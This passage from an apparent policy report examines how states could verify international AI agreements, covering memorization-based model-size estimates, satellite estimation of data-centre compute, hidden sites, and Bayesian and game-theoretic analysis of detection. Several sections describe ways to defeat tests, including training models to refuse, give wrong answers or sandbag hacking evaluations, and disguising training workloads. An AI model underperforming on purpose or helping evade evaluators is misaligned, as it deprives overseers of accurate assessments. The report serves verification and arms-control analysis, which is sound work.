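Nikolić also measures memorization but uses texts that almost every developer's training data contains. Nikolić shows the model between 4 and 24 words from each of 37 works, including *Alice in Wonderland*, *Hamlet* and the Bible, and has it supply the next word. Larger models memorize more of the wording. Across 19 open models that use all their weights for every token, an index computed from the answers predicted size with an R² of 0.95. When Nikolić held out each model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of two of the model's actual size.

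The sizes of mixture-of-experts models were harder to estimate, so Nikolić claimed only a lower bound for them. For 16 open models of this kind, the bound ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. For closed models, whose design is unknown, Nikolić also gave only lower bounds, such as 433 billion weights for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-5.4. These bounds are far below Li's estimates but don't contradict them.

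A lower bound may be more useful to a tester than a wide range. If a state declares a model with 50 billion weights and the test shows that it has at least 400 billion, the declaration is probably false. But a lower bound, like a capability score, can't confirm that a declaration is honest.

### Looking smaller or larger

A model's size is hard to change, but a developer can falsify the result of the recall test as easily as that of any other test. The simplest way is to have the model refuse obscure questions. The test counts a refusal as a wrong answer, according to *IKP*, Stanford AIMS's catalogue entry for the test.

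Ordinary safety training already has a large effect on these estimates. In Li's revised results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%. Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Li's formula converts the two scores to about 1.1 trillion weights for the older model and 49 billion for the newer one. Nikolić's lower bound for Sonnet 4 is 405 billion, so 49 billion is almost certainly far too low.

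A tester can see refusals and treat the result as a lower bound, but a developer could instead train a model to give wrong dates, which would look like a smaller model's mistakes. By Li's formula, spoiling about one answer in six would make a model look ten times smaller. Few users would notice the loss of obscure facts, such as where minor rivers end. Nikolić does not claim that the famous-books test would survive deliberate evasion either, since a developer could train a model to forget the books.

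A state that wanted to impress a rival could instead make a small model look larger by giving it a search engine. Li thought the tested models were probably not looking up answers, because none got more than about 28% of the hardest questions right. A tester would do better to run the test on a machine with no outside connection.

Training data can also distort the estimate, even when the developer doesn't intend to deceive. A large model trained mostly on code and mathematics may get few obscure facts right and so look small. Heavy training on Wikidata and academic databases would make a small model look large, because Li's harder questions come from the same sources. Li has released the questions, so a developer could also train on the answers directly. The tester can counter that by generating new questions from the same databases, which Li says takes a few hours, but this won't help against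 a model trained on those databases.

### Size and capability

Even an exact parameter count would be a weaker guide to capability each year. According to an estimate known as the Densing Law, capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months, or grows about elevenfold a year. At that rate, a model with about 90 billion parameters could match one that had a trillion a year earlier. The estimate comes from calculating how large a reference model would have to be to match a given model's test scores, dividing that by the model's actual size, and following this ratio over successive open-weight models.

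Sturgeon and Chan doubt the Densing Law's exact rate, partly because its authors calibrated it with a family of their own very small models, but Li's revised data show the same general pattern. Among open models of equal size, scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions that CAISI also uses, rose by about two percentage points a month. Recall of obscure facts rose by only 0.13 points a month, where the Densing Law would have predicted about 1.3, and even that small rise could be chance. Sturgeon and Chan also found no improvement in recall, but they note that the law was never meant to cover it. Developers seem to have learned to get much better reasoning from the same number of weights, but not to store more facts in them.

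This makes recall a fairly stable measure of a model's size but a poor measure of its capabilities. Li's revised estimates are 2.2 trillion weights for GPT-4.1 and 1.1 trillion for GPT-5.4, which is newer and more capable. The intervals overlap, so GPT-5.4 may not be smaller, but Nikolić also found no sign that it is larger and gave both models the same lower bound.

The parties to a treaty would therefore have to revise a limit on model size constantly. If the Densing Law held, they would have to cut the limit to about a third of its original value after six months to keep the same capability out of reach. That change is about as large as the recall test's margin of error. A new limit would also miss gains that don't require a new model, such as those from a larger token budget.

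## Estimating systems that cannot be questioned

A developer can use a model for months without letting outsiders query it. To assess what such a model can do, testers have to rely on what the developer publishes or estimate how much computing power the developer could have used to train it.

### Models that stay inside

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* notes that the public had no access to the model.

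Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview in February, but the company held it back from public release, largely because of its skill at hacking. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. In April Anthropic gave a small group of partners access for defensive work. The first public model of the same class, Fable 5, followed on 9 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). That was about three and a half months after staff began using Mythos Preview.

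The American frontier had recently risen by about 460 points in eight months on CAISI's scale. At that pace, it would rise roughly 200 points in three and a half months, about seven times the ±28-point statistical error in CAISI's score for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Even Fable 5's public release did not give users its full capabilities on every topic. Anthropic launched the model with safeguards that pass queries on some sensitive topics to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so a foreign tester who set Fable 5 a series of hacking tasks might have been scoring Opus 4.8. Anthropic did this openly and for safety reasons, but a secret substitution would have the same effect on a score.

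Some earlier gaps were longer. *How useful is the information you get*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, says that OpenAI finished GPT-4's pretraining, the long first stage of training, about seven months before releasing the model, and kept o1 secret for ten months. Redwood thinks competition now pushes companies to release models fairly soon after training and testing them. These gaps don't show a trend, because each is measured from a different event. A model fresh from pretraining still needs months of work, whereas Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview in February.

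Some models are never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and that it had no plans to release. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to release. At the time, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities.

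*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about what companies would do with models able to carry out AI research. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. One participant thought companies would train a large model, keep it private so that rivals could not copy its abilities, and sell cheaper models trained on its outputs. Outside testers would then have access only to the cheaper models.

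Governments have trouble getting information about AI systems inside companies even in their own countries. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem, in which regulators need information about internal systems before they can compel anyone to provide it. Access is possible when developers agree. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. All four companies are American, and METR was not working for a rival state.

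### What a published result proves

Experts can check a mathematical proof without access to the model that wrote it. Outside mathematicians checked the unit-distance proof, so by 20 May OpenAI had a system able to find a proof of that difficulty. This sets a lower bound on the company's capability, regardless of what its products could do.

The bound holds only if the machine did the work. A company trying to impress investors, or a state trying to impress a rival, could present a human team's result as a machine's. OpenAI published a shortened version of the model's reasoning, which makes its account more credible but would not satisfy a hostile examiner.

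A single success also does not establish the model's success rate. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems. If a model can solve one problem in 100 and its developer tries 300, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. OpenAI did publish how often its models succeeded on the unit-distance problem with different amounts of computing, but not how often the model failed on the rest of the collection.

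A proof also doesn't measure a model's other skills. OpenAI had not trained this general-purpose model specifically for mathematics, so it was probably strong in other areas too, but the proof didn't show how well it could hack. The attack by unreleased OpenAI models in July 2026 was better evidence of hacking ability, and it became public without any company choosing to demonstrate that ability. A state that wants to hide a capability will try to prevent both kinds of evidence, so their absence is only weak evidence that it lacks the capability.

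Developers sometimes describe their private models in words. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's description of Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", a smaller improvement than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Axios reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Even with the weights, the staff and good reason to find out, Anthropic could not measure the difference precisely.

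*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report benchmark scores for major internal models at least every 90 days, along with the share of their internal computing used to run them. These reports would help a tester only if someone could check them. If a state discloses nothing, its rivals have to look for its computers instead.

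### Finding the building

A state can monitor another without its permission, using satellites and other independent tools that arms-control negotiators call "national technical means". *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what governments tell it about their nuclear activities.

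Epoch AI, the organisation behind the capability index, provides the best public example for AI. It tracks data centres using commercial satellite images, building permits and company statements. A search often begins with a news report that names only a county. Analysts scan free, low-resolution images for freshly cleared land, then buy sharper ones. In Madison County, Mississippi, they confirmed an Amazon site by comparing its buildings with those of a known Amazon data centre in Indiana.

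Warehouses can look like data centers, so the analysts check for cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. American substations usually stand in the open, while Chinese ones are often inside a plain rectangular building with cables coming out.

Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The database lists 96 sites, with enough power for 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. If the rest of the world's AI chips are about as efficient, the missing 54% would draw nearly 18 gigawatts, as much as almost 180 sites of 100 megawatts each. Most of the missing sites are not secret, and Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent ones. An intelligence agency with its own satellites should find more, but it would also struggle to work out how much it had missed.

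### From fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power a building can use. Analysts count the cooling units, measure their fans, and look up the usual capacity of equipment that size. Epoch AI then calculates

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead.

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies.

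One building at Google's data centre in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these, the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gave the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW. The IT power would be somewhat lower than either figure because of the cooling overhead.

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The manufacturers' specifications allow errors of up to a factor of two, though Epoch AI has not seen one that large in practice. It measured the errors on the same reference cases it used to adjust its model, so the model may do worse at unfamiliar sites. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building that size.

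Other evidence can catch such mistakes. Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, from sources including the substations, cooling equipment and gas turbines. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Substations and turbines supply the whole facility, so the tester has to allow for cooling and other uses. Epoch AI estimates that total facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power. American permits often list the generators and sometimes include blueprints, but a foreign government can keep its permits private.

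Analysts also have to tell from a photograph whether the site is running. At Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia, they looked for water vapour, parked cars and coloured smears over the cooling fans, which indicate that the fans are turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site had 42 MW of IT power in operation in March 2026 and 170 MW by mid-August, so a tester relying on a five-month-old photograph in August would have produced an estimate about four times too low.

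The next step is to divide the power by the amount each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100 chips at up to 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or nearly 1.3 kW per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which brings the total to about 1.45 kW per chip.

Nobody can see the chips from above, so Epoch AI usually infers their type from the owner and the date, assuming that chips go into service about three months after their sale. To compare types, it converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed. Horinger's 170 MW supports about 81,000 of these, at 2.1 kW each. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 199,000 for 237 MW, or 1.2 kW each, and projects 904,000 for 395 MW in 2028, or 0.44 kW each. The same power could support nearly five times as much computing at Omaha in 2028 as at Horinger now.

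Huawei's chips explain part of this. Tom's Hardware reports that the company's CloudMatrix 384 system draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems. Satellite images also don't show how many racks are full, so for some Horinger buildings Epoch AI estimated this using a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the surrounding district.

Conversion figures also go out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since 2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven. If both trends continue, computing per watt at the record sites will double about every 23 months. A tester who still uses the old figure for power per chip after that time will be wrong by a factor of two.

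### The calculation

Once the tester has estimated the power and the chips, the formula for training compute is

compute = (power ÷ power per chip) × operations per second × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training program achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so utilisation is always well below 100%.

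Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power and each chip needs 1.4 kW. The site then has about 71,000 chips. If each can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, about right for an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic, and the program runs at 40% utilisation for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the total is

71,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Wasil and colleagues put the training compute of the most powerful models of 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP. The example site could perform that much computation in four days.

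The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | In the example | Alternative | Result, in units of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 100 MW | 71 MW or 140 MW (an error of 1.4 times) | 1.6 or 3.1 |
| What the 100 MW covers | Computing only | The whole facility | 1.7 |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 1.4 kW | 2.1 kW, as at Horinger | 1.5 |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 1.4 kW | 0.44 kW, as projected for Omaha | 7.1 |
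| Arithmetic | 16-bit | 8-bit, at twice the speed | 4.4 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 20% or 50% | 1.1 or 2.8 |
| Duration | 90 days | 30 or 180 days | 0.7 or 4.4 |

Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations because it believes most frontier training now uses them, and an H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ of these per second. If a treaty limited FLOP without specifying the precision of the arithmetic, parties could disagree by a factor of two about the compute used in the same training run.

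Errors in the five quantities partly cancel. Suppose the tester is 90% sure that each estimate is within a factor of two of the true value, and that the errors are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. If all five were off by a factor of two in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 32, but this is unlikely. The 90% range for the result is a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7, in either direction. For the example site, that range runs from about 5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

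Better electricity data would narrow this uncertainty. An agency with the site's grid records, or a meter on its power line, could measure the energy the site had used instead of estimating both power and time. Wasil and colleagues think even these measurements might reveal only large violations.

Utilisation is harder to observe. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, which would tend to lower utilisation. The tester can avoid guessing by assuming 100% utilisation, which gives an upper limit of about 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the example. Capability scores, by contrast, give only lower limits. The upper limit covers only one site and holds only if the tester has not underestimated the other quantities.

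A state accused on this evidence would want to repeat the analysis. Epoch AI publishes its formulas, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch does not explain in detail how to read the images. The consultancy SemiAnalysis sells its own satellite-based estimates to companies and keeps the model private. Rival governments would need a shared procedure, including rules for what to do when their analysts disagree about a detail in an image, such as a fan.

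### Hiding a site

Disguising 100 MW of heat is difficult. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, but they list several ways to evade detection. A state could build underground, pump the heat into a large body of water, or put the data centre inside a power plant. If the cooling water warmed by 10°C, it would take about 2.4 cubic metres per second to carry away 100 MW. A river or the sea could supply that much, though the warm water might show up in infrared. A power plant would hide the data centre's heat among its own and could supply electricity without a suspicious new grid connection.

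Some ordinary data centers are already hard to assess from outside. Epoch AI says Amazon's standard design has no obvious external fans, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips draw more power, but a state that cared more about secrecy than cost could keep using them.

Splitting a large training run across small sites is another way to hide it. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each could together carry out such a run. At 1.4 kW per chip, each site would need only 7 MW, and 15 of them would match the example site. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss many sites below 100 MW.

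Spreading a training run over many sites used to slow it down a lot, because the chips have to keep exchanging updates to the model. How much it slows a run now is uncertain. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a Chinese network, activated in December 2025, that links 40 cities and reportedly achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. At that efficiency, a 90-day run would take about two days longer. Introl is an infrastructure vendor repeating a claim, so this is weak evidence that anyone could train a frontier model that way. If the claim is even roughly right, developers could easily evade an agreement under which only giant sites are monitored.

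A state can also hide a site's purchases. To detect this, Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing chip imports with the needs of the declared sites and watching for large payments to chip makers. The state can respond by making its own chips, using older ones or buying through shell companies. Employees may be harder to control, since one engineer can reveal a site that has not been found by satellite. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, though Wasil and colleagues caution that a determined state could keep its projects small and prevent staff from contacting a foreign authority.

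Future chips could report where they are. A server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location. Delaying the reply can only make the chip look farther away. As with attestation, the weak point is the key, because an owner who extracts it can have another device in the declared building reply for a chip that is somewhere else.

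### Training or serving

A tester who found every chip would still have to work out what the chips were doing, because the same hardware can train a new model or serve an existing one to customers. Testers often do not even know which company is using a site, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their capacity and the arrangement for each site is often secret. If a training run used half of the example site and customers used the rest, the calculation would overstate the training compute by a factor of two.

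Workload classification means working out what chips are doing from outside signals, such as power use or network traffic, without reading their data. Different kinds of work should produce different patterns. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute and exchange updates in step, while demand for a public service rises and falls with its users. An inspected party that knows this can change the pattern, for example by wasting power during quiet moments or running other jobs alongside.

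Scher and Thiergart therefore think that classifying jobs by power use is probably difficult when a state is trying to defeat it. It might work if the tester had temporary access to the code. The tester could then record the power patterns of known jobs on the same machines and use them to train a classifier. This would make ordinary mistakes less likely, but the state could still run a disguised job after the tester had left.

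They find it more promising to limit the network so that large-scale training becomes impractical. In their example, a group of 128 chips has fast internal connections but only a slow link to the outside. The link is fast enough to carry text but not the updates that training requires.

Training a model across several groups of chips requires far more traffic than generating text. If the 128 chips produce 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, the link has to carry 0.4 megabytes a second. To train a model with 100 billion weights together with other groups, the chips would have to exchange one number for every weight. At two bytes per number, each exchange of 200 gigabytes would take almost six days over the same link, and a standard training run needs many thousands of exchanges. Scher and Thiergart think small changes to existing technology would be enough to limit the link, but someone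 has to install the limit and guard it on site. Training methods that exchange updates less often, or compress them, would make the limit less effective.

Groups of chips connected by a link that carries only text can still contribute to training. Anthropic's staff use Mythos 5 and Model 2 to generate data, which can be used to train later models. A group of chips generating such data would look just like one serving customers. In another common form of training, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Most of that work is also producing text, so groups of chips could send their attempts to a smaller cluster that updates the weights.

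A more intrusive design puts a secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job and control which other chips that chip can contact. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought developers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. This design would provide much better evidence than a power meter, but the state would have to let foreign-approved hardware into its data centres.

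### From computing power to capability

Even a perfect figure for training compute would be a poor guide to what a model can do. For example, Horinger has only 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI. The record capacity doubles every seven months, so this fourteenfold difference corresponds to about 27 months. A tester who judged China's AI by Horinger alone might have expected Chinese models to be more than two years behind. But CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, and UK AISI found an even shorter gap in hacking for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

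The comparison is crude, because nothing shows that either model came from Horinger. Epoch AI thought Chinese developers would prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, and those chips could be anywhere. A real tester would face the same difficulty, because they would also have to decide which buildings to include in the calculation.

Better algorithms further weaken the link between training compute and capability. A developer who improves the model's design, training data or training procedure can reach the same capability with fewer operations. Researchers sometimes express these gains as "effective compute", which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes as converting algorithmic progress into an equivalent increase in training compute. If efficiency triples in a year, a run of 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of the year achieves what would have taken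 6.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start.

The rate is uncertain. According to the Densing Law, the number of weights needed for a given capability falls about elevenfold a year. If developers used the same amount of training text, training compute would fall by the same factor, and the run in the example would be equivalent to about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The saving in compute is probably smaller, because developers often train small models on more text to make up for their size. After one year, the difference between a threefold and an elevenfold gain is almost as large as the satellite estimate's margin of error in one direction. A treaty limit set in FLOP would lose its meaning over time, and the parties could not agree on how fast.

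Post-training adds capability without another large pretraining run, as the step from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro showed. An estimate of K3's pretraining compute made in July would not have helped predict the jump in hacking ability. Post-training also uses computing power, but a tester can't tell from a data center's cooling towers how its owner divides that power between pretraining and post-training.

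After training, the owner can spend more computing power on each task. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues warn that this can raise effective capability far beyond what training compute suggests. UK AISI's hacking tests showed how much a larger token budget can improve performance.

A site the size of the one in the example could do this on a large scale. Producing a token takes about two operations per active weight, so an attempt of 50 million tokens by a model with 100 billion active weights takes about 10¹⁹ operations. At 10% utilisation, the site could run about 60,000 such attempts a day. A limit on training compute would not restrict these attempts, and the site's owner could use a model that someone else had trained.

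Distillation, which Moonshot allegedly used to build K3, can make a country's data centres almost useless for estimating how capable its models are. The developer trains its model on answers from a stronger model, whose owner has already paid for most of the computing that produced the knowledge in those answers.

Suppose a developer collects 10 billion tokens of answers from a stronger model. At $10 per million tokens, they cost $100,000. Training a model with 100 billion active weights on them takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, at six operations per weight per token. The example site could do that in three and a half minutes. How much the model would gain depends on the answers and on what it could already do, and 10 billion tokens would not turn a weak model into a copy of a frontier one. But the training would leave almost no trace in the site's power use, and the computing used to build the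 stronger model would be counted under another company, perhaps in the tester's own country.

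## What an agreement could rest on such measurements

A tester might have good scores for a state's public models, a rough estimate of its computing power and no information about its secret models. Whether that is enough depends on what the state has promised. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification that writers on AI often mix up. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear programmes and tries to detect in time if a state diverts enough material for a weapon. Arms-control verification covers whatever rival states have agreed to limit. It can be very intrusive, as it was under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, or entirely remote, as with the sensor network that detects nuclear tests. Panda and his co-author James McKeon think that political obstacles have hindered nuclear verification more than technical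 ones, and expect the same for AI.

### Five kinds of agreement

| Agreement | Most damaging error | Latest useful detection | Role of capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of large training runs | Missing an undeclared run | Well before training ends | Checking what a declared run produced |
| Tests before wide release | Passing a model with a hidden ability, or testing the wrong model | Before release | Central |
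| Capability ceiling | Missing a secret system or an ability that nobody has brought out | Before anyone uses or copies the model | Central, but able to prove only a breach |
| Limit on training compute | Missing a site, or misjudging its chips | During the run | A cross-check |
| Slowdown | Recording forbidden research as something else | Within weeks or months | Depends on the design |

Under the early-warning agreement that Daley describes, a joint body would monitor the large training runs that each state declares. If the tester discovers an undeclared run only after the state has trained and copied the model, he writes, the agreement "provides information, not a warning". Capability tests can't provide that warning, because the finished model doesn't exist during training. Suppose an undeclared run takes 90 days, and the tester checks every 30 days with a 50% chance of noticing it each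 time. The tester will find 88% of such runs by the last day, but only 50% with two months to go. A false alarm does limited harm, because the accused state can explain what the building is for.

Outside measurements are most useful in an agreement to test models before wide release. Baker and colleagues give the example of requiring developers to test future frontier models for how much they would widen access to weapons of mass destruction. If the risk looked unmanageable, the developer would have to deal with it before large-scale deployment. Because the developer wants to release the model, a tester with doubts can ask for deeper access as a condition of approval. Anyone can also examine the model after release, which gives the tester a second chance to catch a substitution. A developer can still withdraw a model that it serves online, but it can't recall released weights, so the test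 of an open-weight model has to work the first time. A rule about public release would also not cover internal models, so Anthropic would never have had to submit its Model 2.

A capability ceiling is harder to enforce because any violation has already happened by the time anyone scores the finished model. If a tester scored each system every three months and took a month to report, a developer improving at the American frontier's recent pace could be 230 points over the ceiling on CAISI's scale before the other side knew. A gap that size multiplies the odds of solving a given task by nearly four. The parties would have to test models during training or set the ceiling well below the level they fear. False alarms would also be serious, because the remedy is to shut down a system that the state may be entitled to run.

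To verify a limit on training compute, the tester has to find the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the size of a detectable site at 10,000 H100-equivalents, but notes that this number comes from a single analysis, which does not establish the smallest site that could be found. At 40% utilisation, a site of that size could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. A limit much below that would be hard to enforce. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have drafted an agreement that would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. Satellites cannot detect a handful of researchers working on an idea by their heat. Capability tests could help a little with both rules. If a model scored far above others with the same declared compute, the tester would have a reason to ask why, although the declaration could be accurate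 and the score due to distillation or a better algorithm.

A slowdown restricts the pace of progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as moderating the time at which developers build AI systems above a specified capability level. The definition refers to capability, but most of the proposed rules restrict what goes into research. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, compare three of them:

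- A cap limits the share of a company's computing that it may spend on improving capabilities.
- A lag allows the company to use only older models in its AI research, for example models at least six months old.
- A freeze sets a capability level above which the company may not use models for AI research at all.

A cap needs no capability tests, and a lag defined by age needs only proof of which model the researchers are using. An agreement can also define the lag by capability, so that researchers may use nothing better than the company's best model from six months ago. The tester can then give the same tasks to that model and the one in use, which cancels much of the error. A freeze has most of the difficulties of a ceiling. With any of these rules, detection can come later than under a ceiling, because a month of secret cheating usually gains a developer about a month of ordinary progress.

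### Combining results

Suppose that a tester starts with a 10% suspicion that a state is breaking an agreement. The test catches 60% of violations and raises a false alarm in 5% of honest cases. Out of 1,000 such cases, the results would be:

| Result | States in breach | States in compliance | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Alarm | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| Clean | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
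| Clean on two independent tests | 16 | 812 | 1.9% |
| One alarm, then one clean result | 24 | 43 | 36% |
| Alarm on two independent tests | 36 | 2 | 94% |

An alarm changes the estimate much more than a clean result does. It multiplies the odds of a breach by 12 (0.60/0.05), while a clean result multiplies them by about 0.42 (0.40/0.95). Even so, a government that acted on one alarm would be wrong 43% of the time. A clean second test would not clear the accused state either, because it would leave the chance of a breach at 36%, well above the initial estimate.

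The lower figures hold only if the tests are independent. Suppose that 30 of the 40 violators missed by the first test had trained their models to underperform on hacking tasks in general. A second set of hacking questions would miss those 30 as well. If it caught 60% of the other ten, 34 violators would have two clean results, and the estimate would be 4.0% instead of 1.9%. If the second test always gave the same result as the first, the estimate would stay at 4.5%. A second source of evidence adds more when it can fail for different reasons than the first. An engineer's report of a hidden model, for example, does not depend on whether that model underperforms on tests.

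The 60% is also a guess, because nobody has measured how often a test catches a state that is trying to cheat. In the auditing game, specialists with access to the weights caught one of the two sandbagging models in each phase. If the true rate were 20%, a clean result would lower a 10% suspicion of cheating only to 8.6%.

Another problem is that frequent testing raises the chance of a false alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest state that took 12 independent tests a year would have a 46% chance of setting off at least one alarm. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* therefore recommends finding out what typically causes false alarms before the system is used. The parties should also agree on a procedure that reveals more at each step, until investigators can tell whether a technical error or malice caused the alarm.

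### How much detection is enough

A test does not have to catch every violation to deter one. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that could secretly build weapons and a rival that could respond with an arms race or a war. In each period, a secret effort succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the rival detects the attempt with probability τ. Leaving out a small discount for the future, a deal without inspections can hold if

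[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here S is what the two parties save by avoiding an arms race, G is the cheater's gain from having the new weapons compared with being punished, and k is the cost of the effort. The left side is the reward for compliance multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

With λ = 0.1, S = 10 and k = 1, the rival needs to detect only 22% of failed attempts if G is 40, but 67% if G is 80. The 60% test in the example would be good enough only in the first case. This matters for AI because nobody knows how large the gain would be. If a lead in AI gave its owner a lasting monopoly, as Daley thinks possible, a test that could easily protect an ordinary arms agreement might be far too weak.

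In Coe and Vaynman's model, a rival can miss violations but never raises a false alarm, which makes the deal more stable than a real one would be. If an AI agreement ended at the first alarm, and the only risk to it was one test per period with a 5% chance of a false alarm, two honest parties could expect the agreement to last about 20 periods.

Governments also argue about which risks to count. Daley takes an example from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. A state can muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. Opponents of a complete test ban assumed the conditions that made this easiest and insisted that any remaining possibility of a hidden test ruled out a treaty. Supporters pointed to the difficulty of digging the cavity and the consequences of being caught. Both sides made technical claims, but they could not decide how much risk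 to accept from physics alone. Cryptographic backdoors could lead to a similar dispute over AI tests. The proofs are sound, but they don't show how likely a ministry is to keep such a secret for years.

### What inspections give away

Inspections raise the chance of detecting violations but also show inspectors things that have nothing to do with the agreement. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. A workable deal has to reveal enough to prove compliance without giving the other side too large a military advantage, and sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

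They find this pattern in three cases that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on German arms without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count without permission. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered only weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

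Both the questions and the answers in an AI test can reveal sensitive information. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that a test of whether a model understands biological weapons may itself contain knowledge about them. A hacking test that uses an unpublished software flaw reveals the flaw to the inspected party, which can then repair or exploit it. Even harmless questions reveal which abilities worry the tester.

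The test results reveal the inspected party's strengths. If its model is very good at attacking one kind of industrial control system, the tester's government learns which of its own systems to protect first. A low score may be even more awkward to disclose, because a rival that learns how far ahead it is may decide to press its advantage. A tester with access to the weights or the training methods could also steal them.

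A state may therefore refuse a test even if it has kept the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or treat the refusal itself as a procedural violation. Iraq shows the danger of presuming a violation, since Coe and Vaynman conclude that it obstructed inspectors for reasons other than hiding weapons. A refusal is evidence of a breach only if cheats refuse more often than honest states do, and an equal fear of espionage could lead both to refuse equally often.

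### When better monitoring makes things worse

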